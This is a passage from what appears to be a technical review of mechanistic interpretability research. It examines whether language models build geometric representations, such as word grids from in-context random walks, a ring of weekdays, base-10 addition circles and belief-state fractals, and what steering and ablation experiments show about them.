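5. Centring removes the constant pattern. The smoothest patterns that remain have the most variance, and these are the patterns that serve as coordinates.

Words at the edge of the grid have fewer neighbours, which changes the patterns slightly. Calculating the matrix for the 4-by-4 grid shows that the first two components hold 37% of the variance, up from 13% without mixing. One of them gives the words these positions, relative to a corner:

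| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rows 1 and 4 | 1.00 | 0.49 | −0.49 | −1.00 |
| Rows 2 and 3 | 1.24 | 0.63 | −0.63 | −1.24 |

The other component has the same pattern rotated by 90 degrees. Together they give a grid whose middle gaps are about twice as wide as its outer ones. Park and colleagues noticed this distortion in Llama's plots and attributed it to the walk visiting central words more often. The simulation weights every word equally and still produces the distortion, so it doesn't require uneven visits.

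Arditi also plotted individual activations. When *math* followed *plane*, its activations tended to lie between the centres for the two words, and the same was true of other pairs. This supports the idea that a word's activations partly represent the previous word.

### What the simulation leaves out

A real previous-token head doesn't copy a neighbour's vector unchanged. It first multiplies the vector by a matrix that keeps only a limited number of directions, as Arditi acknowledges. If this matrix turned every copy into a direction unrelated to the original, two words would resemble each other only if they had a neighbour in common. On a grid, words two steps apart share neighbours, but adjacent words never do. The first component would therefore separate the words like the black and white squares of a chessboard, and the plot would no longer be a plain grid. The simulation depends on copies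 that still partly resemble the originals, as the activations for *math* after *plane* suggest they do.

The timing is harder to explain, because previous-token heads work from the start of the prompt but the grid becomes clear only after many steps. Yang and Tanaka, who had worked on the original study, give a fuller account with Hu in *Provable Low-Frequency Bias of In-Context Learning of Representations* (2025). In their simplified transformer, each word attends to many earlier tokens, including its own earlier occurrences and those of its neighbours, and averages their vectors. As the prompt grows, these averages stabilise and the vectors for each word converge. Each layer then averages each word's vector with its neighbours' again, which suppresses rough patterns further.

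As a simple model of repeated averaging, suppose each layer replaces a word's vector with half of itself plus half of its neighbours' average. On the 4-by-4 grid, the smoothest patterns have $\lambda = 0.78$ and keep 89% of their size at each layer, while a pattern with $\lambda = 0$ keeps only 50%. After ten layers, the ratio of the rougher pattern's size to that of the smoothest ones has fallen to 0.3% of its starting value.

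Yang and colleagues argue that this averaging causes the energy to fall, rather than the other way round. In Llama, the overall energy fell from layer to layer while the energy of the smoothest patterns rose, as their account predicts. They assumed the attention patterns rather than deriving them, but report that the assumed types cover more than 70% of the attention in real models. The attention to neighbours in their theory is a generalised form of induction, so the theory supports a local origin for the grid.

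They also tested the prediction that averaging makes the model robust to errors. In a walk where 1% of steps jumped to a random word, the model's predictions eventually contained no false moves. Simple counting could also produce this result, because each false move is rare compared with the real ones.

### Changing activations in the plane of the grid

Even if previous-token heads produce the grid, later parts of the model could still use it. Park and colleagues tested this by moving the last word's activation to a different word's mean position on the first two components, without changing the rest of the activation. They then checked whether the model's top prediction was a neighbour of the new word. On the grid, the top prediction was a neighbour in 57% of cases, compared with 17% without the change and 16% after a random one. Changing three components raised the figure to 68%.

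The position on these components therefore affects the prediction. But each word has its own position, so the change also makes the activation look like a different word. If later layers processed *apple* as *sand*, ordinary copying would produce the words that had followed *sand*. The test therefore doesn't show whether the model uses a map of the grid or only the identities of the words.

In *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, Ransome (2026) removed the plane instead. The plane varied a little between walks, so Ransome combined the top two components from each of ten walks and kept three directions, which held 93.3% of the variation among those components.

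| Ablation | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 89.4% |
| Random three-dimensional subspace | 89.7% |
| Three directions from the grid plots | 69.5% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads | 28% |
| Top 32 previous-token heads and the three directions | 20% |

Ransome concludes that the grid is a significant part of how the previous-token heads contribute to the task. The 20-point fall is some evidence that the plane affects the output, but the control is weak. A random three-dimensional subspace contains on average only 3/4,096, or 0.07%, of a vector's squared length, while Ransome's three directions contain much of the difference between the words. A fairer control would remove the same amount of variance from other directions that separate the words.

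The result is also compatible with induction. An induction head uses the record that a position follows *apple*, and averaging such records over a word's occurrences gives the mixture of neighbours in that word's class mean. Removing the plane may therefore damage the records. In that case, the grid's overall shape would be a by-product of the circuit, but the information that forms it would still be part of the mechanism. Removing the plane only after the last important induction head would help to distinguish this damage from a later use of the grid.

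Ransome also found that the plane hardly changed between walks when the words kept their places, but changed almost completely when the same words moved to new places. The model therefore has no fixed plane for every map. Neighbour mixing predicts this, because each word's class mean depends on which words are next to that word.

### Two graphs at once

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, gave Llama-3.1-8B a prompt that switched, in segments of 100 tokens, between a walk on a grid and a walk on a ring, both over the same 16 words. When the prompt contained equal shares of both, PCA showed the grid in one pair of dimensions and the ring in a perpendicular pair. The researchers argue that local copying would have given a single blended representation.

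A blend can contain both structures, however. Take 16 words in a circle, with one ring that joins each word to the next and another that joins it to the word three places on. Give the words random vectors, and mix each vector with the average of its neighbours, half from each ring. This is neighbour mixing with nothing added, and the strengths of its patterns follow from the same $(1+\lambda)^2$ formula:

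| Components | Variance explained | What appears |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 34% | The ring of adjacent words |
| 3 and 4 | 20% | The ring of words three places apart |

PCA components are always perpendicular, and the smooth patterns of two unrelated graphs tend to be nearly uncorrelated. PCA can therefore show the two graphs in separate components even if the model never distinguishes them. The plots show that the class means reflect both sets of transitions, but local copying would also produce this.

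The energy measurements don't strengthen the case. In Kowalyshyn and colleagues' normalisation, a perfect ring of 16 words has an energy of about 0.08, and unrelated vectors have about 1.07. As the ring prompt grew longer, the energy rose from 0.785 to 0.828, slightly further from a perfect ring's value, although the PCA plot became clearer.

They also found that the model needs more context for the grid than for the ring. They interpret this as a bias against complex structures, one that copying wouldn't produce. But the grid has 48 possible moves and the ring only 32, so a model that was copying would also need more context to see them all.

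Kowalyshyn and colleagues also used activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. They took 200 pairs of prompts. The two prompts in each pair came from different graphs but ended on the same word, and the researchers moved the final word's activation from one to the other. An effect of 0 means the prediction didn't change, and 1 means it fully switched to the other graph. The effect was 0.60 at layer 16, 0.86 at layer 26 and 0.99 at layer 30.

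The last figure is unsurprising, because by layer 30 the activation has passed through nearly the whole model and may contain little except the prediction. In the late layers, patching also favoured neighbours that had never appeared next to the final word in the receiving prompt. The researchers take this as evidence against the idea that the model replays transitions it has observed. But the activation came from the other prompt, a walk of 1,400 tokens in which those pairs had almost certainly appeared many times. An induction circuit could have found the answer there before the activation was transferred.

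They averaged activations over 1,000 prompts for each graph and used the difference between the averages as a single steering direction. Adding five times this vector to ring prompts moved predictions 45% of the way towards the grid. A random vector of the same length moved them 2%, and a vector from shuffled labels had almost no effect. The steering result is better evidence of something shared across prompts, because one direction worked for many different final words. But the vector need not encode a map. If the words kept the same places in every prompt, it might only favour words in the middle of the grid, which a grid walk visits more often than a ring walk does. It also remained hard to steer predictions towards neighbours that the prompt had never shown.

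Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that induction and the inference of structure operate together. Their results are consistent with this, but the perpendicular pictures and the patching could be explained without it.

### Transitions the prompt never showed

A stricter test of copying withholds some transitions. Hosseini, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Context Structure Reshapes the Representational Geometry of Language Models*, assigned four words to each place on a hidden 4-by-4 grid. At each step of a walk between places, the prompt showed one of the current place's four words at random. They left certain word pairs out of the prompt even though the words' places were neighbours.

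Gemma-2-27B still favoured the correct neighbours after these words, though less strongly than when the prompt had shown the pairs. Exact copying can't explain this, because there was no earlier example to copy. Looser copying could, because the four words at each place had related meanings. If *snow* had led to *dog*, an attention head that matched words by meaning could predict *dog* after *rain*. Using four unrelated words at each place would rule this out. Hosseini and colleagues also didn't change the activations, so their results don't show whether the model relied on any grid-like geometry.

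### Structure that the model can't use

If the model has a usable map, it should be able to answer other questions with it. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) call a representation deployable if it plays a causal role in the response, and inert if it is present but unused. They tested three sizes of Gemma 3 and one OLMo 2 model on grids and lines of words.

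In one experiment, the walk was either in the model's own reply, which the model continued, or in a user's message, which the model answered after some formatting tokens. The models usually chose a valid next word in the first case but struggled in the second, even though their activations matched the grid about equally well in both. An induction circuit would also struggle in the second case, because it looks up what followed the current token earlier in the text, and after the formatting tokens the current token is no longer a word from the walk.

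In another experiment, the prompt followed the walk with examples that paired a word with the one two places below it, then asked for the partner of a new word. The open models reached about 40% on the 4-by-4 grid. They also reached about 40% when the rule was one step down, but choosing at random among the observed neighbours would score 33% on that task. When the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, some models exceeded 75%, so the rule wasn't the main obstacle. Reasoning models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, did better on lines but failed on grids, although the Gemini models were nearly perfect with explicit coordinates.

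These failures are good evidence that a grid on a PCA plot doesn't mean the model can use it as a map, though the grid may still help predict the next word of the walk. Lepori and colleagues also found that words in the examples matched the grid less well than the same words in the walk, so part of the structure may not have reached the place where the model had to use it.

In *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026) put complete worked examples before the question. Each example had its own walk, its own placement of words and several solved pairs two steps apart. Adding between one and 32 examples improved accuracy on every arrangement of words in all three Qwen3 models that they studied in detail.

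The activations matched the grid equally well with and without demonstrations, as measured by Dirichlet energy and by a linear probe that predicted which words were neighbours. But probes fitted to activations with demonstrations failed on activations without them, because the grid had moved to largely different directions. A PCA plot can look the same after such a move, but the move can greatly affect what the model computes, since the weights of later layers respond to particular directions.

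Matsutani and colleagues then erased the directions that their probes had found. The harm to predictions, relative to erasing random directions, was greater when the prompt included demonstrations. The grid therefore seems to contribute much more to the answer with demonstrations than without them, although its shape and energy are the same in both cases. The researchers note that random directions are a limited control, and that erasing other task-relevant information might do similar damage.

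## The days of the week as a circle

The days of the week form a circle in pretrained language models, and this circle remains in the leading principal components when a prompt shuffles the order of the days. Researchers agree that the seven points lie in calendar order. They disagree about whether the positions between two days mean anything, and about how much a model relies on the circle when it counts from one day to another.

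### Finding the circle

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for concepts that need more than one direction in activation space. They call a set of dimensions irreducible if no rotation splits it into parts that vary independently or are never active together. A circle is irreducible because knowing a point's horizontal coordinate narrows its vertical coordinate to two values.

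They searched GPT-2 and Mistral 7B with sparse autoencoders:

1. Group the latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. An autoencoder tends to cover a circle with many latents pointing to different parts of it, so these should fall into one group.
2. Rebuild each activation from the latents in one group, leaving out everything else.
3. Run PCA on the rebuilt activations. Look for shapes by eye, or score pairs of components for irreducibility.

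Of 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the one for weekdays ranked 9th on a combined score, the one for years of the twentieth century 15th, and the one for months 28th. In each group, the words appeared in order around a circle.

The circle was usually clearest on components 2 and 3. The first component tracked how strongly the group was active, which also determined the circle's radius, so the full shape was closer to a cone. A plot of components 1 and 2 would have shown the cone from the side, and a high-variance direction would again have hidden the circle.

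On questions about days and months, Engels and colleagues also found circles on the top two principal components of unfiltered activations, at many layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. This suggests that the circle does not depend on the filtering in step 2, which removes most of each activation before PCA.

### Moving a day around the circle

These questions took the form "Two days from Monday is", with seven starting days and seven intervals. Mistral answered 31 of the 49 correctly, Llama 29, and GPT-2 8, about as many as guessing would get. GPT-2's activations also contain the circle, so the circle alone isn't enough to do the arithmetic.

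To test whether the other two models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a linear probe from the first five principal components to a circle with day $\alpha$ at $(\cos 2\pi\alpha/7, \sin 2\pi\alpha/7)$. They moved the day token's activation to another day's position on the circle and replaced the rest of the activation with its average over all prompts. In early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the whole activation did.

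It usually had more effect than replacing all five components, but that comparison isn't quite fair because replacing the components left the rest of the activation unchanged, and the rest may have held other information about the original day.

The plane from the sparse autoencoder carried over to other layers better than the plane from PCA. The researchers measured the original answer's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) minus the new answer's, so a negative result means the new answer scored higher. Probes fitted at layer 8 gave −2.01 for the autoencoder's plane and −2.58 for the PCA plane. The same probes applied at layer 6 gave −2.32 for the autoencoder's plane and 0.03 for the PCA plane.

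These experiments are good evidence that the plane identifies the day, but they don't establish that the model counts by moving around the circle. As with the word grid, the change may just make later layers process one word as another.

### Why the days form a circle

The circle probably comes from how often the words appear together. *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, notes that *Monday* appears near *Sunday* and *Tuesday* more often than near the other days.

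Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, worked out what follows if this frequency depends only on the interval between two words. They proved their results for word embeddings, simpler models that give each word one vector. If words $i$ and $j$ have frequencies $P_i$ and $P_j$ and appear near each other with probability $P_{ij}$, the inner product of their vectors is approximately

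$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij}-P_iP_j}{\tfrac12(P_{ij}+P_iP_j)} \approx \ln\frac{P_{ij}}{P_iP_j}.$$

The co-occurrence score of two words is positive if they appear together more often than chance would predict. If the score for two days of the week depends only on the interval between them, each row of the matrix of scores is the previous row shifted by one place, with the last entry moving to the front. The matrix is therefore circulant, and its eigenvectors are waves.

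Suppose each day has a similarity of 1 with itself, 0.5 with the days next to it, 0.2 with those two days away and 0.1 with those three days away. Monday's row of the similarity matrix, ordered from Monday to Sunday, is then 1, 0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5.

1. Give day $j$ the value $\cos(2\pi kj/7)$, a wave that completes $k$ cycles per week. Multiplying by the matrix adds up each day's neighbours in pairs, one before it and one after.
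2. Because $\cos(a+b)+\cos(a-b) = 2\cos a\cos b$, the result is the same wave multiplied by

$$\lambda_k = 1 + 2(0.5)\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7} + 2(0.2)\cos\frac{4\pi k}{7} + 2(0.1)\cos\frac{6\pi k}{7}.$$

3. The sine wave with the same $k$ has the same eigenvalue, so the waves come in pairs.
4. For $k=0$, every day has the same value. Centring removes this pattern and leaves the others unchanged.

| Cycles per week | Eigenvalue | Share of variance after centring |
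|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.60 | Removed |
| 1 (sine and cosine) | 1.354 each | 61.6% |
| 2 (sine and cosine) | 0.542 each | 24.6% |
| 3 (sine and cosine) | 0.304 each | 13.8% |

The first two principal components are therefore a sine and a cosine that complete one cycle per week. Day $j$ has the position

$$\sqrt{\frac{2\lambda_1}{7}}\left(\cos\frac{2\pi j}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi j}{7}\right),$$

which puts the seven days on a circle of radius 0.62, about 51 degrees apart. If all the days were equally similar, any two components would hold only a third of the variance, and PCA would have no reason to prefer calendar order.

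The calendar order around the circle depends on similarity falling as the days get further apart. If we swap the values 0.5 and 0.1, the waves with two cycles per week have the most variance. The days still form a circle, but Monday lies between Thursday and Friday, and the lines joining the days in calendar order form a star.

Karkada and colleagues tested the theory on months rather than weekdays. In 3.37 million Wikipedia articles, the association between two months depended mostly on the interval between them. The months formed the predicted circle both in word embeddings and in the activations of Gemma 2 2B. In the word embeddings, *May* was out of place because of its other meanings, so the researchers left it out when fitting PCA. In Gemma, using the prompt "The month of the year is May" largely corrected its position.

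The circle doesn't depend on months appearing near each other in text. When the researchers replaced every association between months with the value expected by chance, word embeddings with 1,000 dimensions still had the months in the right order. Many other words, such as *ski* and *beach*, are more common at certain times of year, and their associations with the months contain the same cycle. Ten seasonal words were enough to recover the order, but a set of number words was not.

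The theory doesn't cover how a transformer adjusts a word's activation to its context, as Gemma did with *May*. It predicts the relative sizes of the components better than their absolute sizes.

The matrix has seven rows, so PCA returns seven points, and any line between them is added afterwards. This derivation doesn't require positions between the days.

### Steering along a curve through the days

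A circle can also represent a continuous quantity. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) distinguishes features that indicate whether something is present from features that encode a numerical value. The first kind forms a circle only if the data contain suitable correlations. Networks trained on modular addition form circles without such correlations because their features encode a number's value. The weekday circle could therefore be seven separate labels arranged by correlations, or it could represent continuous time, with only seven values named. The mean activations for the seven days would look the same in either case.

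In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) tested what happens between the points. They asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is four days after Monday?" and averaged the last token's activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then fitted a smooth closed curve, or manifold, through the seven means.

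They did the same for the model's outputs, using the probability of each day and the combined probability of all other tokens. The outputs also formed a loop, because the model gives some of the remaining probability to the days next to its answer. Distances along the activation curve had a correlation of 0.99 with distances along the output curve, compared with 0.89 for straight-line distances between the activations.

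The researchers then moved activations from one day to another, either along the curve or in a straight line. Along the curve from Monday to Thursday, the most probable answer changed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday to Thursday. Along a straight line, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, and unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. A measure of how far the outputs strayed from normal ones averaged 0.34 for the curve and 0.93 for straight lines.

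If the days are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the straight line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. That point is at a fairly similar distance from all seven days, so an unclear answer is unsurprising.

Part of the curve's success is also unsurprising, because the researchers fitted it through the means for Tuesday and Wednesday, so the model should give those answers along the way. The gradual shift in probabilities between the means is more informative.

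Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, searching for activations that would move the output along its own curve. The resulting activation paths matched the activation curve better ($R^2$ = 0.77) than straight lines did ($R^2$ = 0.42). They conclude that both curves reflect the same underlying structure. They acknowledge that their tasks were simple, since each answer was itself a value of the concept and they knew the order of the values in advance.

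### Seven steps around the ring

Layer 28 is close to the output, so a smooth change there may reveal little about how earlier layers represent the days. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, therefore fitted the same kind of curve at layer 2. They argue that a curve is a continuous representation only if activations between the days occur naturally and affect the model's behaviour as intermediate values should.

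The researchers mainly used prompts such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They moved the activation of the day's token around the ring in equal increments and measured the response at the final full stop. The output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly in between, so a plot of the response looked like a staircase. The steps became more pronounced from layer to layer. Steering at layer 28 gave a smoother response.

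Gupta and colleagues also found the staircase with Wurgaft and colleagues' questions when they moved the day's token at layer 2. Their late-layer comparison changed both the layer and the token, because the answer token doesn't affect the answer in early layers and the day's token doesn't affect it in late ones.

They also measured sensitivity without following a path. The Jacobian matrix $J = \partial h_{28}/\partial h_2$ describes how small changes at layer 2 affect the activation at layer 28, and its norm $\lVert J\rVert_F$ combines the effects of changes in all directions. Over the disc around the ring, the norm had seven minima, one at each day. These regions of low sensitivity extended inwards and outwards like spokes.

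The table gives the sensitivity between the days divided by the sensitivity at the days.

| Direction of the small change | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random, perpendicular to the space of the day means | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

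In Llama and Mistral, the contrast is large along the ring but modest in other directions, while in GPT-2 XL it appears only along the ring. The pattern resembles the stable regions that Janiak and colleagues found around ordinary activations. Gupta and colleagues caution that researchers don't know what causes such regions or whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations.

The names of the days are separate tokens, which could produce steps in the output. Excluding these names from the output probabilities weakened the pattern, but the seven peaks between the days remained.

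### Time of day and uncertainty

If the ring represents time, the space between Monday and Tuesday should correspond to the hours between them. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B. Putting "very early" before a day shifted its activation towards the previous day, and "very late" shifted it towards the next.

Gupta and colleagues tested the idea with clock times, in sentences such as "It was 7pm on Monday." In a PCA of the activations at the day's token, the first component explained 19.5% of the variance and almost entirely reflected the hour. The ring of days appeared on components 2 and 3, which together explained 25%. The average activation differed from hour to hour, but 99.8% of that variation lay outside the plane of the ring.

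Earlier and later hours shifted the activations around the ring in the directions Engels and colleagues reported, but by at most 6.3 degrees. Neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart, and if the angle tracked time evenly, the hours of a single day would span that whole gap. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted the activations about as much as the hours did.

The steering results were clearer. The researchers used 84 prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and calculated the average hour the model predicted. They then moved the day's activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. On a continuous ring, moving it halfway would shift the predicted time by about 12 hours, but the prediction changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute.

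Moving the activation equally far along an "early" or "late" direction off the ring changed the prediction by −1.8 or +1.1 hours, so the test could detect an effect of time. The model therefore does represent time of day, but not along the ring.

Positions between the days could instead represent uncertainty about which day is meant. Gupta and colleagues varied the wording of sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves" and recorded the activation at the final full stop. As the two days became equally likely, activations moved inwards along one day's spoke or the other's rather than around the ring. For days that were two apart, the average radius fell from 0.56 to 0.43 of the ring's radius, while the average angle from the nearest spoke stayed at about 0.2 days. The same pattern appeared with five other ways of expressing uncertainty, although the spokes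 of neighbouring days were too close together to separate cleanly.

Averaging these activations together would have been misleading. If half of them lie on Monday's spoke and half on Wednesday's, all at a radius of 0.43, their mean lies on Tuesday's spoke at a radius of about 0.27, although the sentence never mentions Tuesday. Gupta and colleagues avoided this by averaging each cluster separately.

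### Removing the shift from context

In natural text, activations at first seem to fill the gaps between days on the ring. Gupta and colleagues took 49,678 web-page excerpts, each 16 tokens long and ending in a weekday. They used about a third of them to find the plane of the ring and projected the rest onto it. Activations for the same day were typically 0.65 ring radii from their centre, and the centres of neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart, so the clusters overlapped.

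This scatter could arise because context moves activations around the ring, or because it shifts all seven days together. To separate the two, let $a_{c,d}$ be the activation for day $d$ after context $c$, and write it as

$$a_{c,d} = m_c + r_d + e_{c,d},$$

where $m_c$ is a shift that the context gives to every day, $r_d$ is the day's own position, and $e_{c,d}$ is whatever remains. PCA subtracts one overall mean, so differences between the context shifts $m_c$ stay in the plot.

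The researchers removed these shifts by replacing the final day in each excerpt with each of the other six. They then subtracted the mean of the seven resulting activations:

$$a_{c,d} - \bar a_c = (r_d - \bar r) + (e_{c,d} - \bar e_c).$$

The subtraction cancels the context shift $m_c$ but would not cancel a rotation, which moves each day in a different direction. After the subtraction, the activations formed seven distinct clusters and the scatter fell to 0.23 ring radii. If the scatter had been independent for each day, it would have fallen only to about 0.60. Most of the original scatter was therefore a shift that the seven days shared.

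The same method would work for any set of words that can replace one another in a sentence. The model has to be run again for each replacement, and some of the resulting sentences may be false or odd.

The seven clusters are weaker evidence about the concept of time, because every recorded token named a day. A better search for intermediate positions would record tokens that don't, such as the last word of "the night between Monday and Tuesday, just after midnight".

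### Concepts with values in between

Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that weekdays are especially likely to have discrete representations because there are only seven. They suggest testing concepts that vary continuously, such as colour.

When Karkada and colleagues treated dates such as "January 1" as single words, the embeddings of the 365 dates followed the closed curves their theory predicts, so the positions between the start of January and the start of February correspond to actual dates. Years from 1700 to 2020 formed an open curve with small kinks at the two world wars, probably because so many Wikipedia articles discuss those years.

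The point halfway along such a curve may not represent the halfway value. *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that twentieth-century years in GPT-2 small appear to follow a logarithmic scale, with larger gaps between more recent years. It also finds that an OpenAI text-embedding model arranges colours in a cycle of hues.

A count of characters also has many intermediate values. Llama 3.1 8B represents the number of characters since the last line break along a helix, which can help it decide where to break lines in text of fixed width. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the model to bring these activations closer to an ideal helix, without training it on where the breaks should go. Its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary fine-tuning on the line breaks reduced the error to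 4.6 characters.

Wurgaft and colleagues studied a continuous quantity, the position of a car in a simulated valley. They used a recurrent network, not a transformer, trained to predict the next video frame. Steering the network's activations in a straight line between two positions produced frames where the car was blurred or its location was ambiguous, while steering along a fitted curve moved the car smoothly up the hill. These frames are good evidence that intermediate points on the curve represent intermediate positions of the car.

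The reported correlation of 0.99 between distances in activation space and in output space is less informative here. The researchers calculated the output probabilities from the distances between activations, so the two were bound to be related.

### Adding in base 10

Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B answers calendar questions by adding numbers. Asked for the month six months after August, it first adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. It doesn't count by moving from one state to the next, which a model could do even if the weekday ring consists of seven discrete states.

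The addition happens at the last token of the question, in the MLP of layer 18. Feucht and colleagues found small subspaces there that hold the starting month and the interval. Just before this MLP, swapping a subspace between two questions changed the answer as expected more than 95% of the time. Just after it, the success rate for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, which suggests that the model had already combined the month and the interval. But a search of the top five principal components found no reliable circle for the answer at this token until layers 22 to 25. The circle for the starting day or month was present throughout at that word's own token.

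They also moved activations between ordinary sums and calendar questions. Inserting the result of "6+8=" into a question about months tended to produce *February*, and inserting the result of "six months after August" into a sum tended to produce 14. Months a year apart gave different numbers, such as 9 and 21, although both correspond to September. A model that only moved around a 12-month circle would give the same number for both.

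The model represents the sum on several circles at once, with periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 20. A number $n$ has the angle $360° \times n/T$ on a circle of period $T$, so adding two numbers means adding their angles.

| Period | Angle for 6 | Angle for 8 | Sum of the angles | Angle for 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0° | 0° | 0° | 0° |
| 5 | 72° | 216° | 288° | 288° |
| 10 | 216° | 288° | 504°, or 144° | 144° |
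| 20 | 108° | 144° | 252° | 252° |

The numbers 4 and 14 have the same angle on the first three circles but different angles on the circle of period 20. None of the identified periods, which go up to 100, can separate 14 from 114. This fits an odd result of the swaps, in which the model sometimes answered 114 instead of 14.

Projections fitted to ordinary addition also revealed these circles in questions about months, weekdays and hours. Feucht and colleagues could steer the answers by changing the angles, but only when they also enlarged the circles tenfold, which suggests that later layers also use other information. Much of the calculation depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in layer 18's MLP. Setting these neurons to zero reduced accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%. Setting the MLP's other neurons to zero instead left accuracy at 86%.

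This account is compatible with the experiments of Engels and colleagues, who changed the day's own token in early layers. The circle can identify the starting day in those layers, and the model can convert it to a number later. But the two groups used different models, and Feucht and colleagues don't claim that their mechanism exists outside Llama 3.1 8B. They studied only questions that count forwards, and they didn't work out how the model converts the sum back to a day or month, a step that often fails. For some questions about months, the swaps produced the correct sum even though the model had answered wrongly.

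Todd and colleagues tried to improve Llama's answers by making the base-10 circles more regular. Llama's accuracy was 36.3% on questions about months with sums up to 96. Ordinary fine-tuning on sums up to 24 raised it to 71.9% and made the activations fit the base-10 circles more closely. Training only the circles for the starting month and the interval, without using the correct answers, raised it to 73.3%.

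The more regular circles accounted for only part of the improvement. When Todd and colleagues copied the activations in the planes of these circles from the fine-tuned model into the original, accuracy rose to just 37.3%. Copying the activations along the 16 directions in which the two models differed most recovered most of the improvement, so the training must also have changed something useful outside the circles it targeted.

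## Hidden Markov processes and star positions: projections fitted to a known answer

Engels and colleagues moved weekdays around a circle using a projection they had fitted to a circle chosen in advance. PCA and t-SNE are not fitted to a target shape, so if their plots show an expected shape, it came from the activations or from a known artefact of the method. With a fitted projection, the shape may also come from the target.

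The usual way to fit one is linear regression. Suppose input $i$ has the activation $a_i$, and theory assigns it a position $b_i$, such as a point on a circle. Regression finds the matrix $W$ and the offset $c$ that minimise

$$\sum_i \lVert W a_i + c - b_i\rVert^2.$$

The rows of $W$ are directions in activation space, like PCA's components, but regression fits them to predict the target, regardless of how much variance they capture. Regression can therefore reveal a circle that PCA misses because other directions have more variance, but it can also produce a circle from activations that contain none.

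### Counting the unknowns

If a linear regression maps 38 activations with 4,096 coordinates each to target positions in three dimensions, it has 4,096 weights and one offset to choose for each target dimension, and only 38 equations to satisfy. Unless the activations are unusually degenerate, infinitely many choices satisfy all the equations exactly. This is true for any target positions, so a regression could also map the same 38 activations exactly onto points on a sphere or a spiral.

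Using fewer coordinates reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If the target is unrelated to the activations, a regression on $p$ coordinates and $n$ points still explains, on average, a share $p/(n-1)$ of the target's variance ($R^2$).

| Points | Coordinates | Average $R^2$ on the fitted points with a meaningless target |
|---|---|---|
| 38 | 8 | 22% |
| 188 | 8 | 4% |
| 188 | 128 | 68% |
| 188 | 187 or more | 100% |

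Researchers should report $R^2$ on held-out points, where a meaningless target scores zero or less on average. Shuffled labels and untrained models are also useful controls. Repeating the whole procedure with shuffled labels also accounts for how much trying many layers can raise the score by chance. Fitting several shapes to the same activations shows whether the expected shape fits better than the others.

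### Belief states in a three-state process

A hidden Markov process moves at random between states that an observer can't see, and emits a letter at each step. Mess3 has three states and three letters. In one version, it stays in its current state with probability 0.7 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.15. The resulting state then emits its own letter (A for state 1, B for state 2, C for state 3) with probability 0.6 and each of the other two letters with probability 0.2.

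To predict the next letter as well as possible, an observer needs a probability for each hidden state. These three probabilities form the belief state $\eta$. After the letter $z$, Bayes' rule changes it to

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(z)}}{\eta\, T^{(z)}\mathbf{1}},$$

where entry $(i,j)$ of the matrix $T^{(z)}$ is the probability of moving from state $i$ to state $j$ and emitting $z$, and $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Before any letters, each state has a probability of 1/3. If the first letter is A, the belief becomes (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Suppose the next letter is B:

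| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief after A | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After the hidden move | 0.480 | 0.260 | 0.260 |
| Multiplied by the probability of emitting B | 0.096 | 0.156 | 0.052 |
| Divided by the total, 0.304 | 0.316 | 0.513 | 0.171 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, every belief is a point in a triangle whose corners each stand for certainty about one state. Each letter maps the whole triangle to a smaller, distorted copy nearer one corner. Each later letter does the same to the copy before it, so the beliefs after all possible sequences form a fractal.

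### Finding the fractal in a transformer

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, trained a small transformer to predict the next letter of Mess3 sequences. For every possible input sequence, they regressed the 64-coordinate activations from the end of the residual stream onto the correct beliefs. The projected activations reproduced the fractal in fine detail.

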